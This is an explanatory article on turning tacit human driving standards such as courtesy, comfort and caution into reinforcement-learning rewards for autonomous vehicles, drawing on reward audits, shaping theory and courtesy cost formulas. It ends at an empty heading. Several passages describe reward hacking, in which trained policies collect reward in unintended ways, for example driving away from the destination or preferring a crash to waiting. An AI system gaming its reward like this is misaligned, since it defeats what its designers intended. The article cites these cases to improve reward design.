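# Encoding tacit human driving standards into reinforcement-learning rewards for autonomous vehicles

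## What good driving asks for and how a reward stands in for it

An autonomous vehicle is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. Many developers train that software partly by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error while a formula, the reward function, scores each step of driving. Besides reaching the destination, the score has to reflect everything else developers want from the car, such as courtesy towards other drivers, a comfortable ride and sensible caution. People recognise these qualities easily but find them very hard to define.

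A tacit standard is one that people apply reliably when they judge driving but cannot state in full. Letting a car in from a side road is an example. Traffic on a main road is moving at about 40 km/h and a driver is waiting to join it. Someone on the main road eases off the accelerator a little early, and the waiting car pulls into the gap without anyone braking hard. A passenger would hardly notice this, but would notice at once if their driver had closed the gap, or had stopped dead and waved while the cars behind braked. No traffic rule required the gap, since the main road has priority. A driver asked afterwards how long the gap needed to be, or how long the other car must have waited to deserve one, would probably make up a figure.

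### Knowing more than anyone can write down

The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began with skills such as riding a bicycle, which a person can do with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. He found the same structure in recognition. People can read the mood in a face but can only vaguely name the signs they rely on, and a medical student who has learnt the symptoms of a disease from a textbook still has to learn to recognise it at the bedside. In each case the observer relies on the details to attend to the whole. Judging a merge seems to work this way too. The passenger attends to whether the driver was considerate, and notices the closing speed and the moment the driver's foot left the pedal only as part of that impression.

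Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that the tacit share of knowledge shrinks as people attend to the particulars. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, and that a teacher's instructions succeed only because an intelligent pupil fills the gap they leave. A reinforcement-learning algorithm optimises the reward formula exactly as the designer wrote it, so it does not fill in what the designer left out.

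It is less clear how much of driving cannot be put into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping it secret or nobody thought to mention it. Somatic knowledge is held in the body, like balance. He argues that both can be made explicit in principle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and he sees no way to make it explicit by building step by step on what people know now, though he allows that some genius may find one. His example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but people must still judge how much variation in the loaf is acceptable.

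A post on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) applies the distinction between somatic and collective knowledge to cycling. Staying upright takes somatic knowledge, while riding safely in traffic takes collective knowledge, because the unspoken conventions of traffic vary so much between places, periods and cultures. If that is right, some qualities of good driving should be harder to encode than others. Courtesy, which depends on what other people expect, should be harder to encode than comfort, which depends heavily on bodies and accelerations that instruments can measure.

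### Custom, conflict and the open terms of the law

Drivers' expectations can differ between cities. In Pittsburgh, when the light turns green, drivers going straight customarily let the first oncoming car turn left across their path. Isegoria's *If some idiot from the South tried to be polite*, a blog post, defends this "Pittsburgh Left" as efficient, since one car waiting to turn can block a two-lane street, but the arrangement works only if both drivers know about it. Elsewhere, the same turn is just cutting across someone who has the right of way, so a formula for courtesy would have to take the city into account.

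It would also have to settle conflicts between people who want different things. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists in automated driving a case with no crash. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting, 20 minutes away at the current speed, when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty, and there is no permitted passing place in sight. The passenger wants to be on time, the cyclist wants room, and the lines are there for safety. The specialists consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the rule, and how they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another depended on the situation.

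Suryana and colleagues point out that human drivers settle such things intuitively and case by case. A manufacturer, however, has to settle them in advance for every car it builds, and strict obedience to the rules does not solve the problem. Suryana, who completed a doctorate on the subject at Delft in June 2026, warned in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that a car which follows all the rules will sometimes create uncomfortable situations, such as a queue building up behind it while it trails the cyclist.

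The law does not define good driving either. British law makes it an offence to drive without due care and attention, and United Nations guidelines compare automated cars with a "competent and careful" driver. Applying either phrase takes judgement, which is what a designer wants a definition to replace.

### Thirty drivers describe good driving

Experts may be able to describe good driving better than ordinary motorists can. In *What makes a good driver on public roads and race tracks?*, Doubek, Salzmann and de Winter (2021) interviewed ten driving instructors, ten Porsche engineers and ten Porsche racing drivers for about an hour each. All but two of the thirty were men. The interviewers asked what makes a good driver, then had the participants imagine judging one from the passenger seat and from the roadside.

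For public roads, the answers centred on posture, where the driver looks, planning, anticipation and smoothness. Seventeen interviewees said that a good driver is not overloaded or stressed. One described the right attitude as "not always insisting on your own rights". Another said a slow driver can make a passenger feel less secure than a speeding one, which is a problem for rewards that encode caution as low speed.

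Much of this describes the person at the wheel. Tense shoulders and a fixed stare help a passenger guess what the driver will do next, but an automated car has neither. The answers about the car's movement rely on adjectives. To sort the interviews into twenty kinds of answer, the researchers wrote a guide with entries such as "adequate distance to the vehicle in front" and "reasonable accelerations and decelerations". Few people would disagree with these standards, but a programmer also needs to know how many metres are adequate.

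Some answers were far more precise. An instructor described learners who brake at a roundabout because a car that is about to leave it has not signalled. The instructor ignores the indicator and looks at which way the other car's wheels are turning and where its driver is looking. This is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which anyone could write down once somebody thought to ask. Other answers suggest that asking has limits. Six participants thought that only unexpected or unusual situations reveal how good a driver is, so a designer who watches normal traffic will see little of what they regard as the real test.

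Doubek and colleagues also asked their interviewees to rate films of driving from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Four of the films showed public roads. The average ratings were as follows.

| Film | Racing drivers | Engineers | Instructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of rush hour in town | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Stopping behind a turning car in town | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Sporty driving on a rural road, another car ahead | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
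| Sporty driving on a rural road, with an overtaking manoeuvre | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Instructors and engineers differ by 1.3 points on the stop behind the turning car, a large gap on a five-point scale. Yet all three groups put the overtaking film last and the stop behind the turning car second to last. People may agree more readily about which driving is worse than about how bad it is, which matters because a reward function has to assign a value to how bad it is. The table is only weak evidence for this, since each group had just ten raters and opinions within the groups varied widely.

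### Turning the judgement into arithmetic

Reinforcement learning divides a drive into short steps, perhaps ten a second. At each step the software receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the car's own speed, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the lane, and the traffic lights. It then chooses an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. The car's path and speed over a stretch of time form a trajectory.

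After each action the reward function produces a number, the reward. Training runs the policy through a great many drives, nearly always in simulation, and adjusts it so that actions which led to a high total become more likely. The total over a whole drive is the return. In its simplest form it is a plain sum, but designers usually discount later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The choice of γ therefore affects how a small delay now compares with trouble later.

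The substance lies in the rewards themselves. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms that researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Most of the designs they reviewed simply add the terms up. Others give each term a weight:

r = w_safety × r_safety + w_progress × r_progress + w_comfort × r_comfort + w_rules × r_rules

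Each term replaces a judgement with something a computer can measure. Caution may become a penalty when the time to collision (the seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed course or speed) falls below a threshold. Comfort may become a penalty on hard acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Designers often measure progress by speed or distance covered. The review has no separate category for courtesy.

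Suppose a designer adds a courtesy term, and the car is on the main road in the scene above. It can slow down and let the waiting car merge ahead of it, or hold its speed so that the waiting car merges behind. Both merges are safe and legal, so the safety and rules terms are zero. Slowing down delays the car by three seconds and causes slight discomfort, which the designer scores as −3 for progress and −1 for comfort. Holding speed scores zero on both but keeps the other driver waiting eight seconds longer, which scores −8 for courtesy. Progress and comfort each have a weight of 1.

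| Weight on courtesy | Other car merges ahead | Other car merges behind | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 0.25 × (−8) = −2 | Merges behind |
| 1 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 1 × (−8) = −8 | Merges ahead |

The road, the cars and the delays are the same in both rows, but the preference flips when the weight passes 0.5. The designer cannot tell from the scene which side of 0.5 is correct. Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for setting such weights by hand, and add that the best values may change with the context or manoeuvre. Designers can instead infer weights from recordings of expert drivers, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, but this takes a lot of computation and varied data.

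Besides setting weights, the designer has to choose whose time the courtesy term counts, and that choice can decide what the car does, perhaps without the designer noticing. Suppose five cars are following close behind and each loses three seconds when the first one slows. If the courtesy term also counts their delay, letting the other car in scores −15 for courtesy, while making it wait scores −8. No positive weight on courtesy can then make the gap worth opening.

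Leaving a quality out altogether has a more predictable effect. *AXE* (2026), an entry to a competition in simulated driving, uses a planner that chooses among 8,192 trajectories that its developers derived from recorded driving. The paper acknowledges that the chosen paths can still be less smooth than human driving, because the selection criteria include neither acceleration nor jerk.

### Shaping, imitation and simulated traffic

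A reward that arrives only at the destination gives the learner little feedback during the drive. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour they think will help, such as keeping up speed or staying in lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward in a way the designer did not intend. Abouelazm and colleagues, who found that published reward terms are often inadequate, give the example of a term for distance travelled, which also rewards a car for driving away from its destination.

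Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving, so it needs no reward formula. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict what the human did in each recorded situation. This is useful when the standards are tacit, because the data show drivers letting others in whether or not those drivers could explain why. *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving model that uses both imitation and reinforcement learning, argues that imitation confines the policy to behaviour someone has demonstrated and reflects the overall quality of the driving only indirectly. This objection is stronger if, as six interviewees thought, only unusual situations reveal differences between drivers, since recordings contain few of them. A common compromise is to imitate first and then refine the policy by reinforcement learning.

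Reinforcement learning also requires other traffic to practise in. One source is self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles. For testing, researchers often use human replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) still uses this method to test driving models, in a simulator that generates realistic camera images.

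*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes replayed traffic as insufficient because it does not react to what the car does. This is an especially serious problem for courtesy. In a replay of the side-road scene, the waiting car pulls out when it did in the recording, whether or not the automated car has made room. A policy that makes room therefore gets no response, and one that doesn't may collide with a car that would in reality have stayed put.

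### Reinforcement learning in cars on the road

Companies now use these methods on vehicles that carry the public. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner training loop in which the driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving from real journeys, and the company generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result before release. Other software on the car checks each trajectory that the driving model proposes. By August 2026 Waymo had tuned the Critic to catch faults ranging from traffic violations to rough turns and uncomfortable braking, so the company's evaluation covers some tacit standards. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), that requires a person to watch the road.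 Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that version 14.3, launched in April, included an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage to improve handling of rare situations. The June release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list that upgrade and, as a separate item, a reduction in minor tailgating. The chipmaker NVIDIA also uses reinforcement learning, as the last of three training stages for its driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Neither Waymo's two posts nor Tesla's update gives the reward function, so outsiders cannot see what number represents a comfortable stop or how many seconds of delay would offset it.

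## An audit of published driving rewards

Unlike the companies, academic researchers publish their reward functions or will explain them when asked. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) assessed whether the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving were sound. The team, from the car-parts maker Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, first posted the study in 2021. They included every paper on the subject they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus a few from driving venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to their researchers, because only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and stopping conditions.

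Designers usually judge a reward by training a policy on it and watching how the car drives. This takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to tell flaws in the reward from flaws in the learning. Knox and colleagues devised eight "sanity checks" that a designer can mostly run on the reward formula itself. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw in the reward, but failing one of the last three is only a warning.

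| Check | What to look for | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference ordering | A higher return for the drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 rewards, one of them for a racing game |
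| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained car that the reward pays for | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | All 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No tally |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the car drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Details of the training problem missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

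### Rewards for a way of driving

Leading textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want and let the learner find out how to achieve it. Thirteen of the 19 papers instead used formulas that rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, or penalised it for straying from the centre of the lane, turning the wheel or changing lanes. These rules match good driving much of the time, so they appeal to designers who cannot define it directly, but they all have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

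Penalties for real outcomes can also conflict with safety. A fuel penalty discourages the burst of acceleration that might avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this conflict is less dangerous, because avoiding the collision will easily outweigh a correctly weighted fuel penalty. Trading one real outcome for another can improve the drive overall, whereas a policy can accumulate shaping reward while the drive gets worse.

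Some shaping is safe, in the narrow sense that it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The usual method adds two terms to the reward at each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ (phi) is any function that gives each state a score, such as its nearness to the destination. Over a long drive the additions cancel:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

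Only the score of the starting state remains, which is the same for every drive that starts there. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that for tasks with no time limit, this form of shaping preserves the full ranking of drives, provided the drives start from the same situations. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, none with such a guarantee. Only one, by Jaritz and colleagues, discussed the harm shaping could do. They trained a car in a racing video game and noticed that it missed the best racing line partly because their reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

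Because of the same cancellation, safe shaping can speed up learning but cannot change which drives score best, so it cannot encode a tacit standard. If a wide berth for a cyclist matters in itself, because a close pass is frightening, then it belongs in the reward itself and the designer has to give it a weight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a hint and a goal is partly a matter of judgement, and they could have classified two further papers either way.

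### A crash halfway against a parked car

Because people find it easier to rank drives than to score them, the second check looks only at order. Where people agree which of two drives is better, the returns should agree too:

A ≺ B exactly when G(A) < G(B)

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than", and G is the return. Knox and colleagues used a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination for A, and a car that never leaves its parking space for B. They could compare the returns under nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth paper's simulator, collisions seemed to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

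One of the seven comes from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, whose simulated car had to drive through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car received a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, minus 0.1 for the time taken. It lost 10 points for a crash and 1 for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a 125-metre route driven at 5 metres per second, the speed with the highest reward, and a time limit of 50 seconds.

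| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 125 steps × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 | 601.5 |
| Never moves | 500 steps × (−0.1) | −50 |
| Arrives | 250 steps × (5 − 0.1) | 1,225 |

A penalty of 10 is mild, despite being twice the reward of 5, because the car earns 10 points in about a fifth of a second. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is even more lopsided. As Knox and colleagues interpret it, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, while each metre of progress adds 1.

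These sums leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and any avoidable penalties the car might incur before the crash. Including either one would not come close to closing a gap of 650 points.

### The break-even crash rate

Two rewards did rank the parked car above the crash. The third check asks how much risk of crashing they would accept before parking scored better. It takes three drives (a crash, a parked car and a successful trip) and looks for the probability of success, p, at which setting out has the same expected return as staying put:

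G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranged, this gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This p is the indifference point. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so for a route of length L the break-even rate is:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections where its view was blocked. It earned 1 for getting across and lost 10 for a crash and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20, success returns 0.8, a crash halfway across −10.1 and staying put −1. Crossing and staying put then have equal expected returns when p, the probability of success, is about 0.835. That is one crash for every 5.6 crossings, counting the crash as half a crossing, or one every 0.11 km if each crossing is 20 metres.

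The strictest of the nine rewards, which Cai and colleagues wrote for driving among crowds of pedestrians, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. (The study's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for it, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The final figure fits the correct value, about −2,342.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives between crashes. They multiplied the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher by setting out than by staying parked.

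The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, while a simulator may count every contact. The training routes also consist almost entirely of difficult driving, whereas human mileage includes long stretches of empty road. If a real driver met only one hazard like Cai and colleagues' crowded junction in each kilometre, the break-even distance would rise from 1 km to about 26 km, which is still only about one-eightieth of the teenager's.

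The test also works on a much simpler reward, in which the car gets +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a crash and 0 for staying put. A 2026 study still used this reward, combined with thirty minutes of human driving. Here p = (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, or one successful trip per crash. The break-even rate is therefore one crash per 1.5 route lengths, or one every 15 km on a 10 km commute.

If the crash penalty is −C instead of −1, the break-even ratio p/(1 − p) equals C, and the distance per crash is (C + 0.5) × L. To break even at one crash per 100,000 km on the same commute, a designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10,000 times the reward for arriving.

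### Objections to the risk test

A penalty that large can teach the car never to move, because a policy crashes often early in training. If it crashes on one trip in ten, its expected return is 0.8 with a crash penalty of 1, but about −999 with a penalty of 10,000. Even with one crash in a thousand trips, the larger penalty brings the return to about −9. A parked car scores 0, so the policy may learn to stay parked long before it has practised enough to drive well.

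Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, which imitation learning could supply, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final penalty depends on the risk people would accept, not on the car's current skill. Knox and colleagues did not test either remedy, so the objection remains a practical difficulty, but it gives no reason to think that a crash is only as bad as reaching the destination is good.

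Another objection is that a lax break-even rate does not make the trained car crash often, because training continues to optimise for a higher return after driving scores better than parking. Under the +1/−1 reward, a policy that succeeds on 99% of trips returns 0.98 and one that succeeds on 99.9% returns 0.998, so training favours the safer policy. Maximising return can produce very low crash rates, as with Gigaflow, a policy trained in self-play that drove great distances in simulation between incidents.

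This is a good argument when the car can be safer without giving anything up, but in traffic being safer often takes more time. In Isele and colleagues' reward, saving a second is worth 0.05 points, and crashing when the car could have arrived loses 10.9. Saving one second therefore raises the expected return as long as it adds less than about 0.46 percentage points, or 1 in 218, to the chance of a crash. Because training maximises return, a perfectly trained car would take a tighter gap that saved a second but caused one extra crash in every 300 crossings.

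The +1/−1 reward contains no time penalty, but discounting adds one. For a car at a junction with its goal just on the other side, waiting ten seconds for a safe gap returns about 0.37, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, as before. Going at once, with probability q of a crash, returns 1 − 2q on average, which is higher for any q below about 32%. Most of the closely examined papers used a γ of 0.99, though with steps of different lengths. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misaligned rewards, alongside shaping and trial and error.

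Sometimes a car faces a choice close to the one in the test. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle, with a reward that penalizes lack of progress. If the car waits long enough, the accumulated penalty exceeds the penalty for crashing, and driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. Human drivers face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to set out in a snowstorm. The break-even rate poorly predicts how often a trained car will crash overall, but it does show how the reward weighs crashes against progress, which will matter whenever caution means arriving late or not at all.

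### Loopholes and missing terms

In the fourth check, if the trained car has picked up a bad habit, the designer estimates the return for a drive with the habit and for the same drive without it. If the drive with the habit scores higher, the reward has a loophole. The classic case is an agent that goes in circles to collect reward for progress repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward. The one example they gave was the racing car that hugged the middle of the track.

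The audit checked each reward for missing attributes against its own list of what matters in a drive: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside. All ten rewards lacked at least one of these, though most included progress, time and collisions in some form. A reward might penalise hard acceleration and still miss much of what passengers dislike, such as braking that is safe but so late that they wonder whether the driver has seen the queue ahead.

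The check for redundant attributes is for the opposite mistake. A reward formula with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills penalizes the same damage twice, which makes the combined effect of the weights harder to understand.

Knox and colleagues found that adding missing terms is not simple either. To measure progress, they first considered the share of the route completed. By that measure, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which have no common unit. For the passenger's experience, they considered asking for ratings after each ride or tracking whether people used the service again, but they were not sure exactly what to measure.

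They also suggest giving every outcome a monetary value, so that the reward terms can be added without separate weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one at $11.6 million. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for frightening a cyclist, so the method would help more with setting the crash penalty than with encouraging courtesy.

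### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until the driving satisfied them. A tacit standard can enter a reward this way, because the designer recognizes acceptable driving on sight and keeps adjusting until it appears. But the designer has judged only the driving that one learning algorithm produced in one set of simulated scenes. With longer training or on other roads, the same reward may produce quite different driving. Knox and colleagues accept the practice for tuning shaping terms that are kept separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

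In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often experts' rewards went wrong in a task much simpler than driving. An agent on a small grid has to find water in one corner and food in another, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and should stay fed for as much of the time as possible. The researchers asked 30 experts to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Of these, 68% produced an overfitted reward, meaning it suited their own algorithm or settings and did worse with others. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

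Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to a misunderstanding of how rewards work. Experts tended to treat the reward as a score for how good each situation is, while the algorithm adds up the scores over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the best plan is to stand by the water and drink forever. In the roundabout reward, −10 for a crash and +5 for good speed likewise seem proportionate for a single moment, but the problem appears when the algorithm adds up the rewards over a hundred steps.

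Other researchers have tried to make the tuning less haphazard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for road scenes in which the current reward leads to bad driving, so the designer can revise the reward before the car encounters them. Scenes that looked difficult were not always the useful ones. In one case, the automated car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The experiments used a simulated designer working from a known correct reward, so they do not show how well a person would do.

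*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) lets users mark stretches of bad driving and explain what was wrong. A neural network learns to recognise similar stretches, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training. In the highway task, the original reward ignored lane changes, and the feedback marked any stretch with more than two changes in five steps. The researchers simulated this feedback too, using a rule they had written. Real users could mark driving they dislike for reasons they cannot put into words, but the result would still be a shaping penalty learned from examples, with no guarantee about the best policy.

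Language models can now write a reward as computer code, read the training results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Later rounds brought diminishing gains, probably because the models, like human designers, mostly adjusted the weights in a sum. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had moved naturally. In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Automating the search for a reward did not produce natural movement, a kind of quality people recognise in driving too, though the study had just two raters and no driving tasks.

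### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Comparing one pair of drives, as in the crash-or-park test, shows whether a reward has a particular flaw. Muslimani and colleagues extended the idea to many pairs and turned the result into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, and the designer calculates which drive in each pair has the higher return. The score is:

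(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only on return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The paper's example again uses a safe drive, a parked car and a crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option, a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the parked car's return, but most people would presumably rather stay parked. The returns and human preferences agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

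The reward gets this respectable score even though it ranks a one-in-ten chance of crashing above not driving. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so easy agreements can mask a serious disagreement. Changing the crash return to −91 would put all six pairs in the right order and raise the score to 1, but the reward would still break even at one crash per 9.6 route lengths. The coefficient tests only the comparisons the designer includes, so exposing this problem would require gambles with much smaller risks. The indifference point gives the break-even risk directly.

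Even so, designers seem to find it useful. When 11 practitioners compared pairs of ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task, they picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked another 11 to tune eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one person's preferences between video clips. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when designers saw the score and 20% when they didn't. With only five or six people in each group, both averages are very uncertain. Policies trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time. Designers who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

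The 2026 study therefore also set the weights automatically, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. It tested this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with separate sets of preferences for fast, aggressive and timid driving. For the timid style, the method set the weight on overtaking to zero and raised the collision penalty from the usual 0.5 to 2.4. The cars collided less, left the track less often and finished further back. For the aggressive style, the collision penalty fell almost to zero and the weight on overtaking rose from 0.5 to 2.7. Those cars crashed more than cars trained on the usual reward, but did not try to overtake significantly more often.

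Muslimani and colleagues labelled the game's fast pairs by lap time and the others by measures such as collisions and departures from the track, without anyone judging the driving. The method recovered driving styles that the researchers had already defined in numbers, which is easier than learning what a passenger means by a timid driver.

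## Courtesy written as a cost to other road users

The review by Abouelazm and colleagues has no separate category for courtesy, but a few researchers have tried to write it as a formula. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), from the University of California, Berkeley, defines it by the inconvenience a car causes another driver. Older planning software predicted what people would do and kept out of their way, which made the cars overly cautious. Newer planners also predict how people will react to the car, and the team noticed that such a planner can gain by cutting in when it predicts that the other driver will brake rather than crash.

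### Extra cost, measured from a baseline

Sun and colleagues did not train their car by reinforcement learning. Ten times a second, its planner looks one second ahead and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same courtesy term would fit into a reward function:

cost = own cost + λ × max(0, C − C₀)

C is the other driver's cost if the car carries out the manoeuvre. It rises when that driver has to slow down, brake sharply or come close to another vehicle. C₀ is the same driver's cost in a baseline case. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C and C₀ matters. The planner assumes that the other driver's cost formula is known and that the driver will respond in the way that minimises that cost.

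Because the cost cannot fall below zero, it penalizes the car for leaving the other driver worse off than the baseline but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but that finding supports a smaller reward for helping rather than none.

They tried three baselines: the automated car is absent, it does whatever would help the other driver most, or it carries on as it was. In a simple lane change, all three produce the same result because the other driver would have continued undisturbed under each. With both cars at the equivalent of about 31 km/h, a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the driver behind brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the other driver could hold their speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind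 the other driver instead.

The baselines give different results in the side-road merge described earlier, where the automated car is on the main road and another driver is waiting to join. Suppose the waiting driver's cost is their delay in seconds, which is nine if the automated car holds its speed and one if it makes room. Making room adds 4 points to the automated car's own cost, as before, and λ is 1.

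| Baseline | Delay in the baseline | Total cost of holding speed | Total cost of making room | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car absent | 0 s | 0 + 9 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Make room |
| Automated car helps | 1 s | 0 + 8 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Make room |
| Automated car carries on | 9 s | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Hold speed |

Holding speed, the manoeuvre in every row, counts as rude under the first two baselines but not under the third. Under the third, the car would not open a gap however heavily courtesy was weighted. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in simulation when a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of an automated car. The car slowed down under the first two baselines and drove straight through under the third.

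The baseline matters only because of the floor at zero. Without the floor, subtracting C₀ could not change which manoeuvre has the lowest cost, because C₀ is the same for every manoeuvre the planner considers at a given moment. In the bottom row, making room saves the waiting driver eight seconds, but the floor turns that −8 into 0. Without the floor, making room would cost 4 − 8 = −4, and the planner would choose it. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding whether letting someone in is a duty or a favour, which is the judgement the formula was supposed to replace.

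*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the speed limit as its baseline and penalizes the automated car for the squared difference between the following driver's speed and that limit. An automated car stuck behind a cyclist would then be penalized for a delay the cyclist caused.

### Whose inconvenience counts

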